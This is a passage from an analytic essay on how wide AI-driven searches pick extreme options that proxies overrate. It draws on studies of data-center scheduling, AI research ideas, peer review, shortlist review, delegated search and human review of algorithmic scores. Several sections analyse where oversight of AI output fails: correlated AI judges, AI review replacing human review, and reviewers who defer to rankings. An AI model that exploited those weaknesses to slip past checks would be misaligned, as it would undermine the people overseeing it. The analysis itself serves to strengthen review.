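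The winning rule also worked outside the simulator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that Google had used the rule for over a year and that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

Google wanted to fit more work on its machines, and the simulator measured roughly that, so the proxy was unusually close to the goal. Past workloads were presumably a good guide to future ones, and Google could measure the result soon after adopting the rule. The rule was also short and readable, so engineers could understand and debug it.

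Google reported the 0.7 percent figure itself and has an obvious reason to publicize its successes. The announcement doesn't give the number of rules that did well in the simulator but failed in production. It also doesn't compare shorter and longer searches, so the result shows that an extensive search can succeed, but not that the extra searching helped.

AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the new version had to pass checks that it still calculated correctly. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean says one circuit design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. A strange design is much less worrying when engineers can check that it does what they need.

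Engineers can also have AlphaEvolve optimize several measures at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even on the measure they cared about most, perhaps because it gave the language models more varied programs to learn from.

But AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a computer can score, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of scope. A city could use AlphaEvolve to improve its traffic forecasts, but the score would come from a model of how people travel, and the city would have to build a road to find out whether the model was right.

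### Research ideas on paper and in practice

The mostly repetitive lists of 4,000 research ideas came from a larger study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The study's AI system removed the duplicates and ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes. Experts then rated the ideas that survived this search alongside ideas written by researchers, and gave the AI ideas higher scores.

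Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether those ratings predicted good research. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, all about ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their idea and wrote a short paper, and expert reviewers rated each project. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether a person or an AI had written the idea.

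| Average rating, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, 4.9 | 5.8, 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4, 4.5 | 5.7, 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, 4.8 | 6.0, 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, 4.0 | 5.4, 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings, and ended slightly lower. This final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but doesn't establish that they were worse.

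Ratings of the proposals were very poor predictors of ratings of the finished projects. The correlation between the two overall ratings was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, though neither figure is precise because there were so few projects. If the true correlation were 0.16, choosing the highest-rated of 200 proposals would improve the finished project by only about 0.4 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.25 for the highest-rated of ten.

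Part of the problem is that a proposal can include expensive work that nobody has had to do yet. One AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with an AI judge, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost their human evaluations this way, and none of the human ideas did. Excluding those six didn't change the main conclusions, though, so losing them explains only a small part of the fall.

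Si and colleagues think a larger reason is that reviewers considered different things once they had results. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of finished projects could see whether it did, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage.

The wide search may have contributed to the fall by selecting for errors that human reviewers also make. The human ideas went through no comparable selection. But Si and colleagues didn't carry out any unranked AI ideas for comparison, so the fall could equally be due to the way language models write proposals. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

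### Testing finalists before choosing

Chemists can tolerate a proxy that is wrong most of the time because they test many finalists. If one molecule in ten works, a laboratory that tests 44 has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A city that builds its top-ranked road scheme without a trial gets only one attempt, so at the same success rate it would have a 90 percent chance of failure.

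Testing a finalist is harder in most institutions. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs. A company deciding between research projects could probably afford to try a few dozen ideas at that price. A city can't build two motorways to compare them, although it could test new traffic signals for a month and change them back.

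Inspecting the top-ranked options helps if people know what a mistake looks like. Lyu and colleagues recognized the false positives on inspection because chemists know where hydrogen atoms belong. In the search of 138 million molecules, human inspection led to more potent choices but didn't raise the hit rate. The experts who rated research proposals knew their field well but still overlooked many weaknesses that became clear once someone had done the research.

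AI widened the search in two of the four cases, data-center scheduling and research ideas, with very different results. Scoring quality probably explains the difference more than the use of AI does. Conventional software did the searching in docking, the clearest example of a top-ranked list full of errors, which supports the view that the problem doesn't depend on AI.

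## Do limits on implementation keep institutions away from extreme options?

Limits on implementation help if they rule out dangerous kinds of option, as a safety law does. A limit on how many options an institution can carry out means fewer choices, but it makes each one more extreme as the search widens.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for relying on limits on implementation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Productivity rose once factory owners had rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

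Applied to the city, the objection is that the top-ranked of 10,000 road schemes still needs money from the council, approval from lawyers, time from engineers and tolerance from residents. Any of these groups can stop a scheme, and they are probably most likely to stop one that looks unlike anything the city has built before. Better AI wouldn't remove these obstacles. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so the systems can't overcome them by improving their own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

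There is good evidence that organizations adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. In *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) report that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI, which suggests that a firm can't just buy it and switch it on.

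But an institution can adopt AI slowly and still search widely, and search could easily be one of the first things it speeds up. A decades-old formula can rank 10,000 job applicants as easily as ten. Electrification required redesigning factories, but a planning office can produce a much longer list of schemes without changing how the city approves or builds them.

### Limiting which options, or how many

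In the earlier example with a fixed boundary, every option that scores above 3 is harmful, and about one option in 740 scores that high. The table compares a city before AI with two cities that use AI to score 10,000 schemes a year.

| City | Schemes scored | Schemes built | Average score of schemes built | Expected number of harmful schemes built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
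| AI search, same building capacity | 10,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 1 |
| AI search, 1,000 times the building capacity | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 13.5 |

In the second city, as in the objection, AI speeds up the search but construction stays slow. The city can build only one scheme, so it picks the top one on the list, which is almost certainly harmful. The third city's selection ratio is still one in ten, the same as before AI. It has to go much further down the list, so nearly 99 percent of what it builds is safe.

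Slow construction reduces the total damage, since the second city builds one harmful scheme a year while the third builds 13 or 14. But the second city still builds about 75 times as many harmful schemes as it did before AI.

A feasibility rule works differently, because it removes options from the list. Suppose the law bars 90 percent of the harmful schemes. The city would then expect 1.35 harmful schemes among 10,000 instead of 13.5, and there would still be a 74 percent chance that at least one remained and ranked first. To bring the risk back to the 1 percent the city faced with ten schemes, the law would have to bar 99.9 percent of harmful schemes. In general, if a search becomes 1,000 times as wide, keeping the risk the same requires a rule that lets through only a thousandth of the harmful options.

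Some rules, such as a ban on building through parks, stop every scheme that would break them, however many the AI system proposes. But a system that keeps refining designs for a higher score may settle on one that causes harm the rules don't mention.

The city can apply a rule before scoring the schemes, or score them first and go down the ranked list until one passes. Both methods select the same scheme, but their costs differ. Software can check all 10,000 schemes against a maximum price, but if each check takes a lawyer a week, the city can check only a few from the top. If all of those fail, it has to pay for more checks, build nothing, or relax its standards.

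A budget can limit which schemes a city can consider or how many it can carry out. A maximum price per scheme excludes expensive designs, while a total budget that covers one scheme a year leaves the list unchanged and makes the city choose from the top. Politics is less predictable, because a council may reject a strange proposal but may also be attracted to a spectacular forecast.

### Does slowness give people time to stop a bad choice?

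Slow implementation can also help people learn from early results. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a hospital wouldn't know when it needed the prediction. A hospital that tried the tool on one ward could have discovered the problem fairly quickly, because sepsis develops over hours or days.

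Early results help only if they arrive before the institution has made many more choices. If the city starts one scheme a year and learns how each turned out after eight years, it will have started eight schemes before it sees the first result. If all eight came from the same forecasting model, they may share a flaw. An online shop that launches one change a week and can judge each after two weeks will have launched only two before seeing the first result.

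Slow construction reduces the number of schemes the city starts, but it also delays evidence of their effects, because nobody can observe the traffic on an unfinished motorway. Some effects take even longer to appear. A road may change where people live over 20 years, and a research grant may not show its value for ten.

The other condition is that people can undo the choice. Suppose each resident loses 3 hours a year because of a transport scheme. If the scheme only retimed traffic signals and the city changes them back after a year, each resident has lost 3 hours. If the scheme was a motorway and the harm takes ten years to become clear, each resident has lost 30 hours by then, and the city may keep the road because removing it would cost too much. Removing it also wouldn't bring back the homes demolished to make way for it.

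Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse what the systems do, and adding circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. These safeguards suit software and trading much better than construction. A city could therefore search widely among signal timings and much more narrowly among motorway plans.

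### How much of AI's extra output gets through?

The best evidence on bottlenecks comes from software development, where records show each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared the output of each developer who adopted an AI tool with that of a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

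| Output | Increase after adopting all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (recorded sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this shrinkage to the human work that remains at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights,

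output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If AI input and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the AI input raises output by 21 percent, and increasing it without limit does so by at most 26 percent. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people set the pace.

The commit data provide much less evidence about extreme choices. Commits are mostly parts of the same product, whereas road schemes compete for a place in the city's plan. Even if we treated every commit as a rival candidate for release, there would be only about 2.2 times as many candidates per release as before. If there were ten candidates before, there would now be 22, and the expected top score would rise from about 1.5 standard deviations above average to 1.9.

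Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may have been worse, or people may not have had time to discover them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures quality only through ratings and downloads.

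*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized software company, shows that institutions can also loosen a limit when it starts to constrain them. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

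Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may have had causes other than AI, and He and colleagues' main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, at 1.46 times. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

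The company avoided a backlog of pull requests by giving much of the reviewing to AI, so human review was not a fixed limit. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are short-term measures that could miss serious failures or code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

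Other organizations may not have loosened review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review rates in open-source AI projects were typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap.

Both throughput studies count finished work. Neither records how many alternatives people considered for each decision or whether the ones they chose had extreme scores, so neither tests the argument about search directly.

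### When checking costs more than searching

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu present a general theory of this kind of bottleneck. They argue that automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but that the cost of verifying the result can't fall nearly as fast, because verification depends on human time and on how long the results take to appear. Verification therefore becomes the scarce input, and the most dangerous tasks are those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

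The theory also explains why firms might knowingly use unchecked output. Suppose a full check of a new design costs $20,000, and 5 percent of designs are harmful. A harmful design would cost the firm $100,000 and other people $900,000. The firm's expected loss from skipping the check is $5,000, so it saves money by not checking. But the total expected loss, including other people's, is $50,000, which is more than the check costs. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear more of such losses.

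They also expect the number of skilled checkers to fall. Experts usually develop their judgment by doing routine work early in their careers, and if AI takes over that work, fewer people will gain the experience. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction from a model.

A wider search makes checking more expensive, even when checking stops at the first safe scheme. In the boundary example, about 14 of the 10,000 schemes are harmful, and all of them rank above every safe one. To reach a safe scheme, the city would have to run about 15 full checks at $20,000 each, or about $300,000 in total. With a million schemes, about 1,350 harmful ones would come first, and the checks would cost about $27 million. The cost of checking rises in proportion to the number of schemes, while the best safe score barely rises, since it can't exceed 3.

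However, verification doesn't always depend on human time, as Google's checks on its redesigned chip circuit showed. The theory fits road schemes and research grants much better, because no program can quickly confirm that they will achieve what people want.

### Peer review with a fixed capacity for checking

In *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, Lei You, Lele Cao and Iryna Gurevych model what happens when a conference receives more papers but can't check more of them. A thorough check reveals a paper's true value, T. Without one, reviewers rely on a proxy judgment, which adds a random error, Δ. If q is the share of papers that the conference can check, the model gives each paper the score

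S = T + (1 − q)Δ.

The error is independent of the true value and averages zero. The covariance of S and T is therefore just the variance of T, while the variance of S is Var(T) + (1 − q)²Var(Δ). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation between score and true value = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. The table applies this to an invented conference that can thoroughly check 1,000 papers.

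| Papers submitted | Share checked (q) | Correlation if r = 1 | Correlation if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 4,000 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.49 |

If papers differ greatly in value (r = 1), their scores remain fairly informative even when reviewers check only a tenth of them. In a mature field where most papers are about equally good, r is higher and the scores become less informative much faster.

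The formula somewhat overstates the correlations, because it assumes reviewers partly check every paper. If they check some papers thoroughly and the rest not at all, the (1 − q)² term should be 1 − q. With 2,000 papers, the correlations would then be 0.82 and 0.58 instead of 0.89 and 0.71.

With all-or-nothing checking, unchecked papers will also take most of the highest places because their scores are more widely spread, just as tunnels with unreliable forecasts outranked traffic signals. A conference that gives an award to the highest-scoring of 10,000 papers would probably choose one that nobody had thoroughly checked. The overall correlation therefore understates the danger for highly selective choices.

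Scarce checking also changes what researchers do. In the model, they divide their effort between doing good research and making a paper look good, and the second helps them only if nobody checks. The reward for appearance is (1 − q)γ, where γ measures how much such effort raises the proxy score. If this exceeds the reward for even the first bit of effort on good research, researchers put all their effort into appearance.

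In an invented case, the reward for further research effort falls steadily from 1 to 0 as a researcher does more of it. With γ = 0.8, researchers put 60 percent of their effort into good research when reviewers check half of all papers, and 28 percent when reviewers check a tenth. If AI tools make polishing a paper easier and raise γ to 1.2, researchers put no effort into good research when reviewers check a tenth of papers. This shift toward polishing is adversarial Goodhart, so its harm adds to any harm from an honest search.

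The model is not based on data, and it assumes that conferences randomly choose which papers to check. You et al. instead recommend first checking quickly whether each paper's main claims come with testable code, data or proofs, and fully reviewing only the papers that pass. A grant office or a city could similarly require a testable forecast before it ranks a proposal. This limits the kind of option considered, and software could apply much of it to a very long list with little effort.

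They also recommend thoroughly auditing a random sample of accepted papers. Even a small chance of an audit makes it riskier to submit work that only looks good. The audits would also show how large the errors are among accepted papers, which a conference needs to know before deciding how far to trust its highest scores.

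## Could a human reviewer catch the bad options on an AI-made shortlist?

A reviewer can catch many of the bad options, but needs information that the score lacks, the authority to reject every option, and a list that contains something worth approving. An AI system that ranks 10,000 options usually gives the reviewer only a *shortlist* of the few with the highest scores, so the reviewer is making a second selection from the options that passed the first.

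### Reviewing the top five

In the earlier example with a fixed boundary, every option that scores above 3 is harmful, and the harmful options outscore every sound one. Among 1,000 options, about 1.35 are harmful on average, so a shortlist of the top five contains at least one sound option about 99 percent of the time. Among 10,000 options, about 13.5 are harmful on average. The top five are then almost always all harmful, and the reviewer can prevent harm only by rejecting the whole list.

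Suppose the reviewer has an 80 percent chance of spotting each harmful option, independently of the others, never rejects a sound option, and approves the highest-scoring option that looks sound. The reviewer misses a single harmful option 20 percent of the time, but misses at least one of five 67 percent of the time, because the chance of catching all five is only 0.8⁵ = 33 percent.

| Options scored | Chance that all five are harmful | Chance of a harmful choice without review | Chance of a harmful choice with review |
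|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nearly 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 74% | 24% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 67% |

A longer list gives the reviewer more choice, but that may not help. The next table shows the chance of a harmful choice from 10,000 options, for different list lengths and different ways of choosing among the options that look sound to the reviewer.

| Length of shortlist | Reviewer approves the highest-scoring | Reviewer picks at random |
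|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |

Lengthening the shortlist from one option to ten mostly adds harmful options that the reviewer might miss. A list of 50 includes about 36 sound options, but any harmful option the reviewer misses still outranks them all. A reviewer who ignores the scores does much better, though mostly because the list is longer. Picking at random from the 50 without any review, which is essentially quantilizing, would lead to harm only 27 percent of the time.

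### Rejecting the list and searching again

If the reviewer rejects all five options and the city keeps its existing roads, no harm follows. But if the city runs a new search of 10,000 schemes and sends the reviewer another five, the new list is just as dangerous as the first. By the third list, the chance that the reviewer has approved something harmful reaches 96 percent.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a similar process, in which an AI system generates N candidate answers and submits one that a checker accepts. If each candidate has a probability s of being accepted, and a probability a of being both accepted and correct, then

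chance of submitting a correct answer = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which rises toward 1 as N grows. The ratio a ÷ s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on N.

Suppose 5 percent of the options that reach a reviewer are sound, and the reviewer approves 90 percent of sound options and 20 percent of harmful ones. Then a = 0.045 and s = 0.235, so only 19 percent of approvals are sound. After ten options, there is a 93 percent chance that the reviewer has approved at least one, and an approved option is probably harmful. If the reviewer approved 10 percent of harmful options instead of 20, the sound share of approvals would rise to 32 percent. Extra searching could not produce that increase.

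Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had language models write programs until one passed a set of basic tests, then ran more thorough tests on that program. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, so the programs that passed were more likely to be faulty. When the researchers penalized faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where a solution that passed only after many failures was more likely to be wrong.

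A city that rejects a whole shortlist should therefore doubt the score. It could revise the forecasting model or look further down the ranking before it pays for another search.

### When the reviewer shares the score's errors

The reviewer's 80 percent catch rate has to hold for harmful options that score well, which may be much harder to spot than other bad options. Suppose a city has 100 bad schemes. Ninety have unrealistic costs, which lower their scores. The other ten would flood a neighborhood, which doesn't affect their scores because the data contain nothing about drainage. Of the 100, only these ten rank high enough to make the shortlist. A reviewer who sees the same score, summary and data might catch all 90 schemes with unrealistic costs in a training exercise but miss all ten on the shortlist.

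*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that review AI-written code. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only check the code against itself. Suppose a score and a reviewer each miss 20 percent of flaws. Both will miss a given flaw 4 percent of the time if their misses are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they have the same blind spots, in which case the reviewer catches nothing the score missed.

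Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If k reviewers' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k times the variance of a single reviewer's error. An average of m independent reviewers has 1 ÷ m times that variance, so the k reviewers are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

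Extra votes still help on some tasks. In Iyengar's analysis, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Using a majority vote of nine judgments instead of a single judgment slightly increased the acceptance of wrong answers and barely changed the final results. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the final results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

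People might make better reviewers because their errors differ from an AI system's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) acknowledges Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working separately also make correlated mistakes. But it argues that what matters is whether the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the system that produced the work, and that people and models learn differently and from different data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), however, suggests that people could find unfamiliar errors harder to recognize. Both could be true, since a reviewer who doesn't share a system's blind spot may still not know where to look for it.

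More capable AI may also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. When Iyengar reanalyzed programs from 17 language models, 1.5 percent of the faulty programs from a weak model passed the basic tests, compared with 31 percent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer faulty programs, so fewer may still get through overall. But an institution that measured how often its reviewers catch mistakes from an older system should measure again after upgrading.

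### Close matches in a fingerprint database

A wide search can mislead the person who checks its results, as a fingerprint case shows. The FBI searched its fingerprint database for a print connected with the 2004 Madrid train bombings and wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Authorities held him for 14 days before the FBI withdrew the identification and apologized, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

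The computer ranked prints by similarity, and the examiner then judged similarity by eye. In a very large database, the closest wrong print can look very much like the right one. The watchdog's 2006 report, which Forensic Resources quotes, warned of this "elevated danger of encountering a close non-match". The examiner used more detail than the computer, but both relied on the same kind of evidence.

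The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that experts who reviewed the error also blamed it on the examiner searching the database before he had fully analyzed the crime-scene print. They found that the strength of the computer's match had influenced his first judgment. The office also reported that the FBI said it would introduce blind checks that included decoys (prints that don't match).

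Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model the effect of seeing a ranking first. An algorithm and a person each rank the options imperfectly. The algorithm passes on its top few, and the person picks one. In the simplest version, there are three options, the algorithm passes on two, and the person and the algorithm are equally accurate. At one moderate level of accuracy, their model gives these chances of picking the best option:

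- 67 percent for either one alone;
- 69 percent together, if the person ranks the options independently;
- 55 percent together, if the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds errors to it.

Donahue and colleagues prove that review under this extreme form of influence always does worse than the algorithm alone, however long the shortlist. Real reviewers presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Hiding the scores and shuffling the list should make them more independent, and takes almost no effort.

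### Setting the acceptance rule in advance

An institution can also decide what it will accept before anyone searches. In economics, models of *delegated search* describe a decision-maker who can't search directly but can accept or reject what a better-informed searcher proposes. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, worked out how much the decision-maker loses when the searcher has different interests. In their model, the searcher learns what each of n options is worth to both sides and proposes one. If the decision-maker rejects it, both get the status quo, worth zero.

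For example, suppose a contractor examines ten road schemes, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the city. The best of the ten is worth 91 on average. If the contractor's interests are unrelated to the city's and the city accepts any proposal, the city gets 50 on average. If the city announces that it will accept only schemes worth at least 80, the contractor has to propose a qualifying scheme to get anything. There is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten qualifies, and qualifying schemes are worth 90 on average, so the city expects about 80.

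Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some threshold always secures at least half the expected value of the best option, however badly the searcher's interests conflict with the decision-maker's. Ignoring ties, the threshold θ is the median of the best option's value, which gives an even chance that at least one option exceeds it. Let T be the sum, over all the options, of the expected amount by which each exceeds θ, counting zero when it falls short. The proof then has three steps:

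1. The best option's expected value is at most θ + T.
2. Half the time, something exceeds the threshold and the decision-maker gets at least θ.
3. When one option exceeds the threshold, there is at least an even chance that no other does, and the searcher then has to propose it. The decision-maker therefore also collects at least half of T.

Together, the last two steps give at least (θ + T) ÷ 2, which is at least half the best option's expected value. The guarantee rises to 63 percent if the two sides' interests are independent and values vary continuously. For large n, the guarantee approaches 75 percent if the decision-maker can also see how much the searcher would gain and can therefore demand more from proposals that benefit the searcher greatly.

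An AI system that proposes the highest-scoring option fits this model, with the score replacing the searcher's interest. In the boundary example with 10,000 options, suppose the city could verify an option's true value and the system could identify which options would pass. The best sound option would be worth about 2.98, and the city could get nearly all of that value by setting a high enough threshold. But if the city can check only the score, every threshold that admits sound options also admits the harmful options that score higher.

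The city also needs to know roughly how options vary in value and how many the searcher examined. Suppose it expects a search of ten schemes and sets its threshold at 80, but the contractor secretly examines 10,000. About 2,000 will qualify, and the contractor can propose whichever is most profitable, even if it is worth barely 80 to the city. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing the size of the search matters more than knowing how much the searcher would gain.

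The guarantees weaken when the city can't easily verify value. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a review of this research by Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), describes a model in which the decision-maker can only allow or forbid particular actions in advance. In that model, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best option's value.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models a searcher who can lie about an option's value and a decision-maker who can pay to inspect it. If asking for a proposal is free, the decision-maker can choose in advance either to inspect the searcher's single proposal or to adopt, without inspection, the option with the highest expected value. The better of these two policies achieves at least a third of what the best possible policy would. Choosing a package of options is harder. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026)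 cites an earlier rule that secures about 11 percent of the best package's value under a broad class of limits, including budgets.

### What an effective review needs

The reviewer must have the power to reject every option. If the rules require a choice from five harmful options, even a perfect reviewer will have to approve one. The city also needs an acceptable alternative, such as keeping its existing roads for another year, or its officials will probably feel pressure to approve something.

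The shortlist should include some options with more ordinary scores. Replacing one of five harmful options with a sound one lowers the chance of harm from 67 to 33 percent if the reviewer picks at random among the options that look sound, but only to 59 percent if the reviewer favors high scores.

With the boundary at 3, review works much better when all five options are drawn at random from the top 1 percent than when they are the top five. If the reviewer again catches 80 percent of bad options and picks at random among those that look sound, the chance of harm is about 3 percent and the expected goal value is about 2.4, up from 1.8 for a random draw without review. Reviewing the top five gives an expected goal value of −2.0, counting a rejected list as zero.

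Reviewers also need evidence that didn't go into the score. For a road scheme, that could be a drainage survey, a temporary trial, or a forecast from a team that uses different data. The city can test whether this evidence helps by adding high-scoring schemes with known serious flaws to the options and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses most of them, the city should not treat the reviewer's approval as a safeguard.

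Finally, the reviewer needs enough time for each option. A reviewer with 40 hours a week can spend eight hours on each of five schemes. If faster searches produce ten such lists a week, each scheme gets 48 minutes. If the reviewer's catch rate then falls from 80 to 50 percent, the chance that at least one of five harmful schemes gets through rises from 67 to 97 percent.

Better screening may not make up for a larger workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications as before and halves its error rate, but still approves one and a half times as many harmful ones. It also points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare faults, which makes a very accurate AI system harder to supervise. Planted flaws might help with this too, because they give reviewers more flaws to find.

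## What do human reviewers do in practice with AI recommendations?

Reviewers catch some mistakes in AI recommendations but miss many, and they sometimes replace good recommendations with worse choices. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary cases, such as a typical bail hearing or job application. Very little of it covers the few top-scoring options from a very wide search, which matter most to the argument about extreme choices.

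### Child-welfare workers with faulty scores

Some of the best evidence that people can filter comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave these workers a statistical tool that uses government records to predict how likely a child is to go into care or be reported again. The worker sees a score from 1 to 20. If the score for going into care is 18 or higher, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

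Some families got the wrong score because a technical fault made database queries return zeros instead of the real figures. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers' decisions followed the wrong scores or the correct ones. Their data covered 11,802 calls.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of the marked cases that didn't qualify under the correct score. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Those extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the underrated families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with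 15 percent of the others in that range.

The wrongly marked cases are the closest match to an overrated option on a shortlist, because their scores were too high. Workers dismissed 43 percent of them, compared with 34 percent of all marked cases. They therefore investigated 57 percent of the wrongly marked cases and 66 percent of all marked cases, so review cut the share of cases that were wrongly marked to 86 percent (57 ÷ 66) of its original level. If 20 percent of the marked cases were wrong, about 17 percent of the investigated cases were.

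That is a real but small improvement. The figure may understate the workers' skill, since a family with a lower correct score could still have needed a visit. But if a reviewer caught only 43 percent of harmful road schemes and the city's shortlist contained five of them, at least one would get through about 99 percent of the time.

The workers also had several advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could look up the original records, including family histories that the tool had miscounted, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a score with no explanation, which may have encouraged them to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they can't tell from their data how much each one mattered. They also wonder whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

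The workers gave the tool some weight. Before the county adopted it, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory mark, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18 to 21 percent.

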